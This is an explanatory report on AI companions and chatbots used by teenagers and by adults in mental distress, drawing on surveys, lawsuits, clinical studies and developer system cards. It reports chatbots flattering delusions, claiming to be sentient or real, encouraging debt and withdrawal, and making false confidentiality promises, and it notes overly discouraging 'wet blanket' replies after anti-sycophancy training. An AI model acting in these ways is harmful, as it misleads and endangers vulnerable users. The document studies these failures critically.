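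Gallup likewise found more loneliness among young people who used AI for companionship, but couldn't tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. About 93% of its respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion presumably had human friends too.

### A friendly chatbot and a plain one

Kim and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's manner changes how young adolescents see it. They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student who complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In both, the chatbot encourages the student to talk to the group.

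The *relational* chatbot sounds like a friend. It tells the student that it cares and is proud of them, and says, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The *transparent* chatbot is polite and sympathetic, but it points out that AI doesn't have feelings and describes what many students find helpful.

Among 253 adolescents, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27, not included in these percentages, didn't want to talk to either. Parents were more cautious on their children's behalf, but 53% still chose the relational chatbot, while 29% chose the transparent one.

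| Adolescents' ratings (from 1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Seems human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for characteristics such as age and gender. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can drop the friendly language without seeming less useful to a 13-year-old.

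Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one, by about half a standard deviation, and reported more stress and anxiety. They also had poorer relationships with other children than adolescents who liked both chatbots did. Symptoms of depression didn't differ significantly, but the researchers relied on parents to report these, and parents may not notice them.

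This pattern suggests that a chatbot that talks like a friend will appeal most to young people who have little support elsewhere. The comparison is small, since only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style. Participants also chose between transcripts without talking to a chatbot, and their choices don't show whether they would rely on a chatbot's advice. Isaac might like the friendlier reply and still ask his sister what to do.

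### What teenagers write about their companions

Namvarpour and colleagues looked for longer relationships in 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They paraphrased the posts to protect the writers and sorted passages from the posts into 53 topics.

Some writers used a chatbot to explore who they were. One tried different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than with a person, and came to realise that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Others described painful experiences through fictional scenes, which felt easier than talking about them directly.

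Roleplay also changed some people in ways they hadn't chosen. One writer noticed their personality drifting towards the characters they played, and another was uncomfortable with how much they had begun to resemble theirs. An adult might recognise this as a mood or a phase, but a teenager has less of an established self to compare it with. Teenagers have always imitated singers and older siblings, though, and the posts don't show whether a chatbot's influence lasts longer.

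The writers who described dependence mostly wrote about giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with other people. One kept choosing the chatbot over revision when exams were close. Another did well in several hard classes but was still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke, so good grades can hide the problem. Attachment also affected decisions about money. One writer kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable.

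Leaving could also be difficult. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot. Another had a panic attack when the site was unavailable, and a third built a replacement for the platform because they could not bear to wait for it to come back.

The researchers were bound to find many accounts like these because their search favoured posts that combined words about attachment with words about distress or impairment, and they instructed the model that extracted passages to prioritise dependence, difficulty stopping and loneliness. They inferred ages from clues such as mentions of exams and parents, and did not verify them. The posts are good evidence of the forms that dependence can take, but they cannot be used to estimate how many teenagers experience it.

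### What parents notice

Berkane and colleagues avoided part of this bias by collecting posts from general forums for teenagers and for parents instead of forums devoted to companion apps. They found 1,489 relevant posts in the teenagers' forums and 139 in the parents' forums, and used a language model to sort them into categories.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
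| Using AI for emotional support or personal advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the differences depend on what parents can see. Isaac's mother might notice that he is on his phone at one in the morning, and she would certainly notice sexual messages if she read his chats. A conversation about leaving the orchestra could affect his life more than the sexual messages, but it is the least likely to worry her because it would look like any other conversation.

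In their posts, 39% of parents mentioned restricting access to chatbots and 37% mentioned supervising use, usually by reading chats, while only 3% had used a chatbot together with their child. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Most parents (58%) were not comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

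The teenagers also saw risks other than dependence. Some objected to chatbots' remarks about ideal bodies or worried about the lack of confidentiality. But one believed a chatbot's prediction that they wouldn't reach a goal, because they thought an AI knew better than they did, and another described a friend who let Character.AI make daily decisions. Talking to a chatbot also helped one teenager understand that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault.

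The comparison has some weaknesses. Parents often post in these forums because something has gone wrong, and some were writing about small children. Five per cent of the parents' posts is only seven. The researchers also couldn't match teenagers with their own parents, so the two groups may differ partly because they were describing different children.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

Studies of real accounts depend on what young people choose to reveal, but researchers can also pose as teenagers in trouble and check whether a chatbot replies safely. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, cites such tests involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug or alcohol use. Companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of the simulated crises and directed the user to relevant help in only 10%.

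Such tests have a clear standard, because professionals broadly agree that a chatbot should help a suicidal child reach another person. The results are weak evidence of how chatbots handle everyday conversations, which rarely involve emergencies. They also can't show whether Isaac should stay in the orchestra, since a safe reply could reasonably support either choice. The closest test for his case would check whether the chatbot asked what had happened and suggested waiting.

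*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks and incidents, that describes Character.AI chatbots grooming users who posed as minors and engaging in sexualised roleplay with them. Namvarpour and colleagues found a complaint on Reddit from someone who had told a chatbot that they were underage, after which it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact in the story. This account suggests that the problem isn't only a product of tests, in which adults posing as children may push a conversation further than a child would.

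Jones also reports that in a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me," although it had no way to keep that promise.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have shaped public debate about chatbots and children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Setzer had been in a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot.

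His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company late that year. Her central allegation was that Character.AI had sexually and emotionally abused her son and that this resulted in his death, according to a later article by Harrison Dupré for the news site Futurism. Several other families sued, and Character.AI settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Saha and colleagues' summary of the complaint, the parents allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and gave him information related to self-harm. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, so the alleged dangers extend beyond companion apps.

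Neither the Raine complaint nor the Character.AI settlement is a court finding that a chatbot caused a death. A complaint states what a family believes and hopes to prove, and companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a teenager may confide in a chatbot because he is already in danger. But a transcript can establish what a chatbot wrote to a child in crisis, and a company can be at fault for a dangerous reply even if the reply didn't change the outcome.

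### Character.AI's restrictions and sale

In 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company described its measures as in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2026 Character.AI announced further measures, including stronger monitoring and help for users who mention self-harm.

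Some writers in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection objected to such age restrictions. They tended to accept limits on sexual content, but argued that many teenagers used the apps for comfort and creativity. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were still a minor. Another stopped using a platform that asked to verify their face, because they feared hackers or being identified.

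Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its app and its users' data up for sale. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré reports that the bidder was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its bid to open the auction, and that the judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

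Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They claimed the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Jones argued that the court should delay the sale until it knew whether Character.AI had the right to collect the data and train its models on it.

According to Harrison Dupré, the judge approved the $10 million bid as the starting point for an auction scheduled for 1 December. A sale that excluded minors' accounts might still include the account of a 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth, because the company might have recorded it as an adult's.

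Adults can weigh the risk that a company will go bankrupt and their private conversations will be sold, but a 13-year-old who tells a chatbot about an eating disorder is unlikely to consider it. Such a sale matters for advice as well as privacy, because an archive of these conversations would be valuable to anyone who wanted to know what persuades a particular teenager.

### Access or exclusion

There is a case for keeping young people off AI companions even without proof that the average teenager suffers. Companies can't easily tell which children are vulnerable, and the children most attracted to a friendly chatbot may be those with the least support. Companion chatbots usually failed in the simulated crises. Teenagers might also lose little without them. In a four-week trial with adults, Kirk and colleagues found no measurable average benefit to health from a relationship-seeking chatbot,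 though an average for adults can't rule out a large benefit to an isolated 15-year-old.

The case for access is strongest for young people with nobody safe to tell. Suppose that a year later Isaac starts to wonder if he is gay, and his parents have often said that they wouldn't have a gay son in the house. A chatbot could tell him that nothing is wrong with him, explain that he needn't decide on a label yet and help him find a youth group or a school counsellor. If he would otherwise tell nobody, denying him access could leave him worse off. For this reason, Berkane and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify outright restriction.

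But Isaac would have nobody to correct bad advice. If the chatbot told him that honesty always brings families closer and helped him write a message to his parents, he could lose his home. A teenager who can talk to an aunt or a teacher has some protection against a mistake like that. A chatbot's errors may therefore do the most harm to the young people who could benefit most from using it.

The two sides disagree partly about what young people would do without the chatbot. Some would talk to a friend or a parent, so the chatbot displaces that conversation. Others would say nothing, or move to an app with fewer safeguards. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of users had told nobody, which fits either possibility because users may have kept quiet about the chatbot while discussing the underlying problem with someone. A before-and-after study of the teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI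 could have helped answer this, but none appears to have been published.

"Access" also covers very different things. The evidence against sexual roleplay with minors, and against characters that act hurt when a child wants to leave, is much stronger than the evidence against letting a teenager ask a plainly artificial assistant about a friendship. Banning romantic roleplay would still have a drawback, since some of the Reddit writers said it helped them understand what they wanted from a relationship. That drawback seems less serious than exposing children to chatbots that ignore a refusal. A rule that suits a 10-year-old could also be needlessly strict for a 17-year-old.

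Involving parents doesn't solve the problem for everyone. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and developmental psychology experts excerpts from young people's real Character.AI conversations. Both groups saw some benefits, such as practice for real relationships. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns over time.

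The parents and experts also disagreed about when to alert an adult. The parents wanted notifications about sensitive subjects, including sex, and monitoring that reflected their family's values. The experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis. In Isaac's home, the parents' approach could reveal his secret to the people he most needs to keep it from. The experts' approach would keep that conversation private but could still bring help if he wrote that he wanted to die.

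## Adults in distress or with mental illness

Ruth's message about her job, "I can't keep doing this", could have come from someone who was lonely, depressed, manic or losing touch with reality. A chatbot would receive much the same words each time, but the same sympathetic answer could affect each person differently. The experiments on quarrels showed that agreement also sways people with no known vulnerability. Illness can add to the danger by removing the doubts that would normally make someone wait before acting.

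### The same reply in four states of mind

If Ruth is lonely, her judgement about work and money may still be sound. But when the chatbot agrees that nobody else understands, her colleagues may seem less worth confiding in. She may also get most of her daily conversation from the job she hates. If the chatbot treats resigning only as an escape, it leaves out the loss of that conversation, which Ruth may not notice until she has been at home for a month.

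When a user is depressed, it matters whether the chatbot validates their feelings or their predictions. "It makes sense that you're exhausted" acknowledges how the user feels, while "You're right, nothing will ever improve" endorses hopelessness, which is a symptom of depression even though it feels to the user like a conclusion drawn from the facts. Agreeing with such predictions tends to support withdrawal, such as resigning, cancelling a visit or not ringing the doctor. Flatly contradicting the user isn't much better, because someone who feels dismissed may stop talking.

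Mania has almost the opposite effect. The Australian Psychological Society quotes a description of it that includes grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep. A manic Ruth might feel wonderful after three hours in bed and decide to resign and start her own billing company. Her sister would probably be alarmed, but the chatbot is available at four in the morning and may reply with matching excitement. If Ruth puts £9,000 of her £11,000 into an office lease, she has about six weeks of living costs left. A delay might give the episode time to pass or someone time to get her treatment, but the chatbot's agreement helps her act before either can happen.

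A man with bipolar disorder alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*).

A delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Clinicians generally ask about the fear a delusion causes, and try not to argue with the belief or endorse it. Suppose Ruth is convinced that her manager is having her followed. If a chatbot agrees with her, she can cite it to her family as a second opinion, and if they still doubt her, she may decide that they are involved too.

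In Futurism's *Reality Break*, a plaintiff named Jacquez says he felt that ChatGPT had "all this power and data behind it" and was telling him he was right, while his family had doubts, and this drove them apart. He kept using it after his first hospital stay. According to transcripts in his lawsuit, ChatGPT was calling itself a sentient, spiritual being within a day of a memory upgrade in April 2025. He says he was already psychotic by then, meaning that he had lost contact with reality.

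### What Hannah Madden alleges

Hannah Madden's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns many kinds of potentially harmful advice, including advice about money, work and identity. No court has tested her account, and much of what is publicly known about it comes from her lawyers.

Madden was an account manager at a technology company and began using ChatGPT for work in 2024. By June 2025, when she was about 32, she was asking it about spirituality outside working hours, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025). She mentioned seeing a squiggly shape in her eye, a common experience. The chatbot called it a "third eye opening", according to *ChatGPT told them they were special*. It allegedly then answered her in the voices of divine beings.

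Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by one of the two organisations representing Madden, alleges that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. It allegedly pushed her to quit her job, then encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and use up the credit on her cards. She says it told her that she was "not in deficit" but "in realignment", and that divine forces would wipe out the debt.

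When police came to her home, ChatGPT allegedly advised her to refuse their help. Doctors later had her committed to hospital, and she came out deep in debt.

If the transcripts match these allegations, the financial advice was indefensible whatever her state of mind. Divine forces don't determine how much debt a person can bear, and a chatbot can refuse to say they do without any psychiatric expertise. As with Rita Chesterton's breakdown, it is much harder to establish that the chatbot made her ill. A court would need to know how she was sleeping, thinking and spending before June 2025, which the chat logs alone can't show.

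### Jacob Irwin and the California proceedings

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, is on the autism spectrum and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes how he allegedly came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had found a way to travel faster than light. He had been using the chatbot 10 to 15 times a day, but in May 2025 he sent it more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. When his mother confronted him, ChatGPT allegedly told him that she looked at him as though he were still 12. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August and lost his job and his house.

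Irwin's mother later asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong, and it produced a list of "critical failures", including encouraging him to use it too much. The lawsuit treats this list as an admission. The list is weak evidence, because a chatbot that tends to agree with users would probably have agreed with her. The original conversations are much better evidence of what happened.

Both lawsuits belong to a group of seven filed on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs argued that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and sycophancy fostered dependence, and asked for one judge to handle their cases and the Raine family's earlier suit. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. Coordination lets the parties share documents, witnesses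 and preliminary rulings. It does not determine whether the allegations are true, and the cases can still go to separate trials.

The plaintiffs' lawyers said all eight original cases involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, when OpenAI released and withdrew an unusually sycophantic update. That update can't explain all of the harm, because Madden was asking her spiritual questions in June, weeks after OpenAI had restored the earlier version.

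Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding and approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more private suits filed in October were expected to join (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

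OpenAI called the events in the November lawsuits "incredibly heartbreaking" and told Steakin that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company promised to start with the facts and to make its case respectfully. In court it argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect the company from stricter product liability rules. A court could decide a case on that argument without establishing what caused the plaintiff's illness.

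### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

The lawsuits can't show how common such crises are, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives a rough indication. It estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" (quoted in Raicu).

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and that the same share showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. The Decoder notes OpenAI's caution that these are rough estimates and that the categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

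The two percentages for psychosis and mania also suggest that the signs are easy to miss. If the people OpenAI flagged sent an average number of messages, only about one in seven of their messages showed a sign. If they wrote more than average, as Irwin did, the share would be smaller. Most of their messages might look like anyone else's questions about work or dinner.

Signs of mental illness in a message are not enough for a diagnosis. To diagnose mania, a clinician would ask how long the symptoms had lasted, how much the person was sleeping, whether they had taken drugs and how they were managing at home. Software that reads messages can't check any of this. It might flag a novelist writing a paranoid character or a man describing his brother's breakdown, and it would miss a person with psychosis who uses ChatGPT only for recipes.

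The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, one of several illnesses that cause psychosis. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, more than 2.6 million of them would have had schizophrenia before they used it. So all 560,000 people in the estimate could, in principle, have been ill anyway. The number matters even if chatbots cause no illness, because these people would still have been asking one for help at a dangerous time.

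Multiplying 0.07% by the number of people who use ChatGPT today would give a misleading answer because both the users and the models have changed. In OpenAI's own automated tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, compared with 27% for the previous version, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. A chatbot that stops elaborating on a delusion may receive fewer delusional messages, which would lower the rate without making anyone healthier. Better detection could raise it. The rate also can't be generalized to other chatbots, particularly companion apps, whose users may be lonelier.

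### Case reports and clinical records

Doctors can examine patients, so their reports provide some information that lawsuits and company statistics can't. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman in California who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself, and that she could reach him through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania. The chatbot at first told her it couldn't replace her brother, but later assured her she wasn't crazy.

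She also had depression, took a prescribed stimulant and had not slept for about 36 hours, any of which could have contributed. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, then became ill again about three months later, after returning to chatbots and again sleeping badly. The relapse is consistent with the chatbot having played a part, but equally consistent with sleep loss.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about 21% of theirs. These claims were much more common in long conversations. The claims could have kept people talking, or people who talked for hours may eventually have prompted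 them. Many participants came from a support group for people with such experiences, so the study describes what severe cases look like but can't estimate how many there are.

In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Other patients had used chatbots for company or to learn about their illness.

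The true number of affected patients is almost certainly higher than 38, because staff would write about a chatbot only if the subject came up, and few would have thought to ask in 2023. But some of the 38 may have become ill for other reasons. The researchers couldn't compare similar patients who did and didn't use chatbots, so the records show that psychiatric staff were seeing the problem, but not that chatbots made patients worse on average.

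### A cause or a symptom?

People disagree about the chatbot's role in these cases, and the boldest claim is that it causes a new illness. So far there is little reason to think the illness is new. The plaintiffs' lawyers use the term "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not a recognised diagnosis. A new illness should differ from known ones in its symptoms, its course or its response to treatment. The woman in California had a familiar kind of delusion, and she improved on ordinary medication. Patients have also long had delusions involving new technology, such as messages from radios and televisions.

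A more modest claim is that a chatbot can trigger psychosis or mania in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, at least for the time being. Irwin's lack of an earlier diagnosis fits this claim, and *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the November lawsuits describe harm to people with no prior mental health issues. But people without a diagnosis might have become ill anyway, since first episodes of bipolar disorder often come in a person's twenties or thirties.

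Some first episodes will also coincide with heavy chatbot use by chance. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) puts the rate of new cases at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite a figure of 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States. At the international rate, about 18,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 5%, it would cause about 900 more cases a year. That would be a serious harm, but very hard to detect in national statistics. A few dozen lawsuits cannot show whether an increase of that size has occurred.

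A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it makes an existing illness worse or its consequences more severe. Fortune (2025) describes a suit over a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, which alleges that Stein-Erik Soelberg was "already mentally unstable" when he encountered GPT-4o. The claim that a chatbot amplified an illness is easier to believe than the others, because it requires only that some people are ill when they open the app and that chatbots sometimes agree with false beliefs, both of which are well supported. A lawyer can also point to specific consequences. If a manic man would have spent £500 on his own but spent £20,000 after a chatbot praised his plan, the chatbot did harm even though it didn't cause the mania.

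The sceptical view is that the chatbot is only where the symptoms appear. Mania makes people talk a lot and sleep little, so a manic person with a phone may well send a message every two minutes. On this view, Irwin's illness caused his 1,400 messages. That could be true at the start of an episode but not later, if the replies kept him awake for another night. More than one explanation can therefore apply to the same episode, and the right one may differ from case to case.

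Better studies would follow people from before they became ill and record their sleep, mood and chatbot use daily. If heavy use regularly came before lost sleep and grandiose ideas, the case that it triggers illness would be much stronger. If the lost sleep usually came first, heavy use would look more like a symptom, though it could still make the illness worse. The distinction may matter less for someone's savings than for psychiatry, since people can lose just as much money when chatbot use worsens an illness as when it triggers one.

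### Older adults

Bereavement, isolation, hearing loss and dementia become more common with age, and bad financial advice becomes harder to recover from. A 35-year-old who loses £10,000 could replace it in a little over eight years by saving £100 a month, but an 80-year-old on a fixed pension may never replace it. Age alone doesn't make someone vulnerable, though, and many 75-year-olds have more savings and more experience of bad advice than Ruth does.

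A chatbot with memory may store wishes that a user with dementia no longer understands. For example, a woman may have told it two years ago, when she understood the consequences, that she wanted to leave her house to her son. If she repeats the wish now because the chatbot reminded her of it, her agreement is weak evidence that she still understands or wants this. Her daughter might notice that she has lost track of the conversation, but a chatbot could easily treat a fluent answer as consent.

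The best-known case involves a false claim rather than bad advice. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Reuters, 2025) describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured him that she was real and gave him an address to visit. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries. An adult without his impairment might have dismissed the invitation.

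Some evidence suggests that older people benefit as well, though much of it is weak. New York State's Office for the Aging announced in 2023 that ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion for older people, had reduced loneliness among its users by 95%. The announcement did not compare them with similar people who didn't have the device. Those who kept using it were probably the ones who liked it, and the visits and phone calls involved in setting it up may also have helped. It is hard to find trials that are large enough to separate these effects and long enough to show whether older people make better or worse decisions with a companion.

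### When there is no professional to ask

Many people in distress who turn to a chatbot don't have easy access to a therapist. *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 499 American adults who had a mental health condition and had used a language model. Nearly half had used one for mental health support. Of those, about 90% gave accessibility as a reason and 70% gave affordability. About 63% felt it had improved their mental health, while 9% reported a harmful response.

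These figures are self-reported, and someone in a manic episode would probably report feeling very well. Still, for a person facing a six-month wait, a sympathetic reply tonight may be much better than none. A chatbot can also help with practical steps that depression makes difficult, such as finding a low-cost clinic or writing down symptoms for a doctor.

A trial of a chatbot built for treatment gives stronger evidence of benefit. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned about half to use Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Participants rated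 their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a therapist.

A bond with a chatbot can accompany real improvement, which is a reason not to treat every attachment as a danger. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from expectation or from having something to do each day. The trial did not test treatment for mania or psychosis, where a warm and encouraging manner carries different risks, or measure whether participants made better decisions about work or money.

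Therabot also differed from the chatbots most people use. The researchers had trained it on conversations written to reflect good therapy, and staff read its messages and could step in if someone was in danger. A person who turns to a general assistant because no professional is available has no such staff reading the messages. If she stops sleeping and starts giving her money away, she may tell the chatbot first, and nobody who knows her will have seen the message.

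## What developers can change, and how well it works

The company behind Ruth's chatbot could have trained it to take her side less readily, limited which stored notes it used, or had it ask about her finances before offering to draft a letter. The company could also give different versions to different users and help people who want to stop using the chatbot. Developers have published test results for some of these measures, but nearly all the tests measure what a chatbot writes rather than what users do afterwards.

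### Retraining Claude on relationship advice

Claude gave more sycophantic replies about relationships than about any other kind of personal guidance, so Anthropic focused on relationships when it trained its next models. It first looked at how users had pushed back when Claude gave way. Some had criticised Claude's initial assessment, and others had supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic built artificial relationship scenarios from these patterns and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The grading therefore relied on a written standard instead of human raters' preferences, though a model still had to interpret that standard.

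Anthropic then ran what it calls stress tests. It took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave a new model the first part of each conversation and presented the earlier replies as its own. Because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, changing course is harder under these conditions. If an earlier model had already agreed with Maya ten times that Daniel was manipulative, the test would show whether the new model agreed an eleventh time.

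Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas of personal guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

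Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new scenarios for comparison. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the newer model. If some came from Opus 4.6, that model was tested partly on its own past failures. Claude models graded the replies in both the training and the test, so they could have missed the same mistakes twice. The stress tests are also deliberately hard, so the result doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell to 12.5%.

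Training a model to agree less can also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. If Ruth had a good offer from another hospital, a chatbot that listed everything that could go wrong might persuade her to stay in a job she ought to leave.

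### Tests for emotional reliance and self-harm

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model) introduced a test for emotional reliance. Another language model checks replies for content that breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The updated GPT-5 complied with these rules 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version, according to Windows Central. OpenAI then made the test part of its standard checks before a release, according to its *GPT-5.1 System Card*.

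Even a perfect score wouldn't show that fewer people had become dependent. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a moderately friendly chatbot produced the most attachment, and much of what it wrote probably wouldn't have broken any rules.

The improvement also looks smaller by other measures. On the automated test, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that the same update reduced unsatisfactory replies about mental health by 65% in real use. Experts who reviewed difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These figures can't be compared exactly, because they cover different subjects and compare GPT-5 with different models. But they are a good reason not to read the test's 97% pass rate as the share of real users whom ChatGPT handles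 well.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, not to engage in romantic roleplay with users who appear to be under 18, or to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas of a test of responses to users under 18, including emotional reliance and self-harm. The test uses unusually difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails teenagers in everyday use.

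Long conversations are still a weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in tests with single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, at least 99% of replies were harmless. The next table shows how often models replied appropriately throughout a longer conversation on the same subjects.

| Model | On Anthropic's own site | Without added instructions |
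|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% (± 14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 94% (± 7) | 60% (± 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% (± 6) | 63% (± 10) |
| Opus 5 | 90% (± 9) | 69% (± 9) |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, but the difference between the columns is large. On its own site, Anthropic adds written instructions that include guidance on self-harm. A company that builds a companion app on Claude has to write its own instructions, and those for an AI playing a devoted girlfriend might not mention self-harm.

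Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way to relieve difficult emotions, even while discouraging it, and sometimes validated people's fears about seeking help. Anthropic changed the model's instructions before the launch, which partly fixed the problem. Anthropic also found Fable 5.1 less likely than an earlier model to promise to always be available or present itself as a confidant in conversations about eating disorders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports mental health results similar to those of Opus 5.

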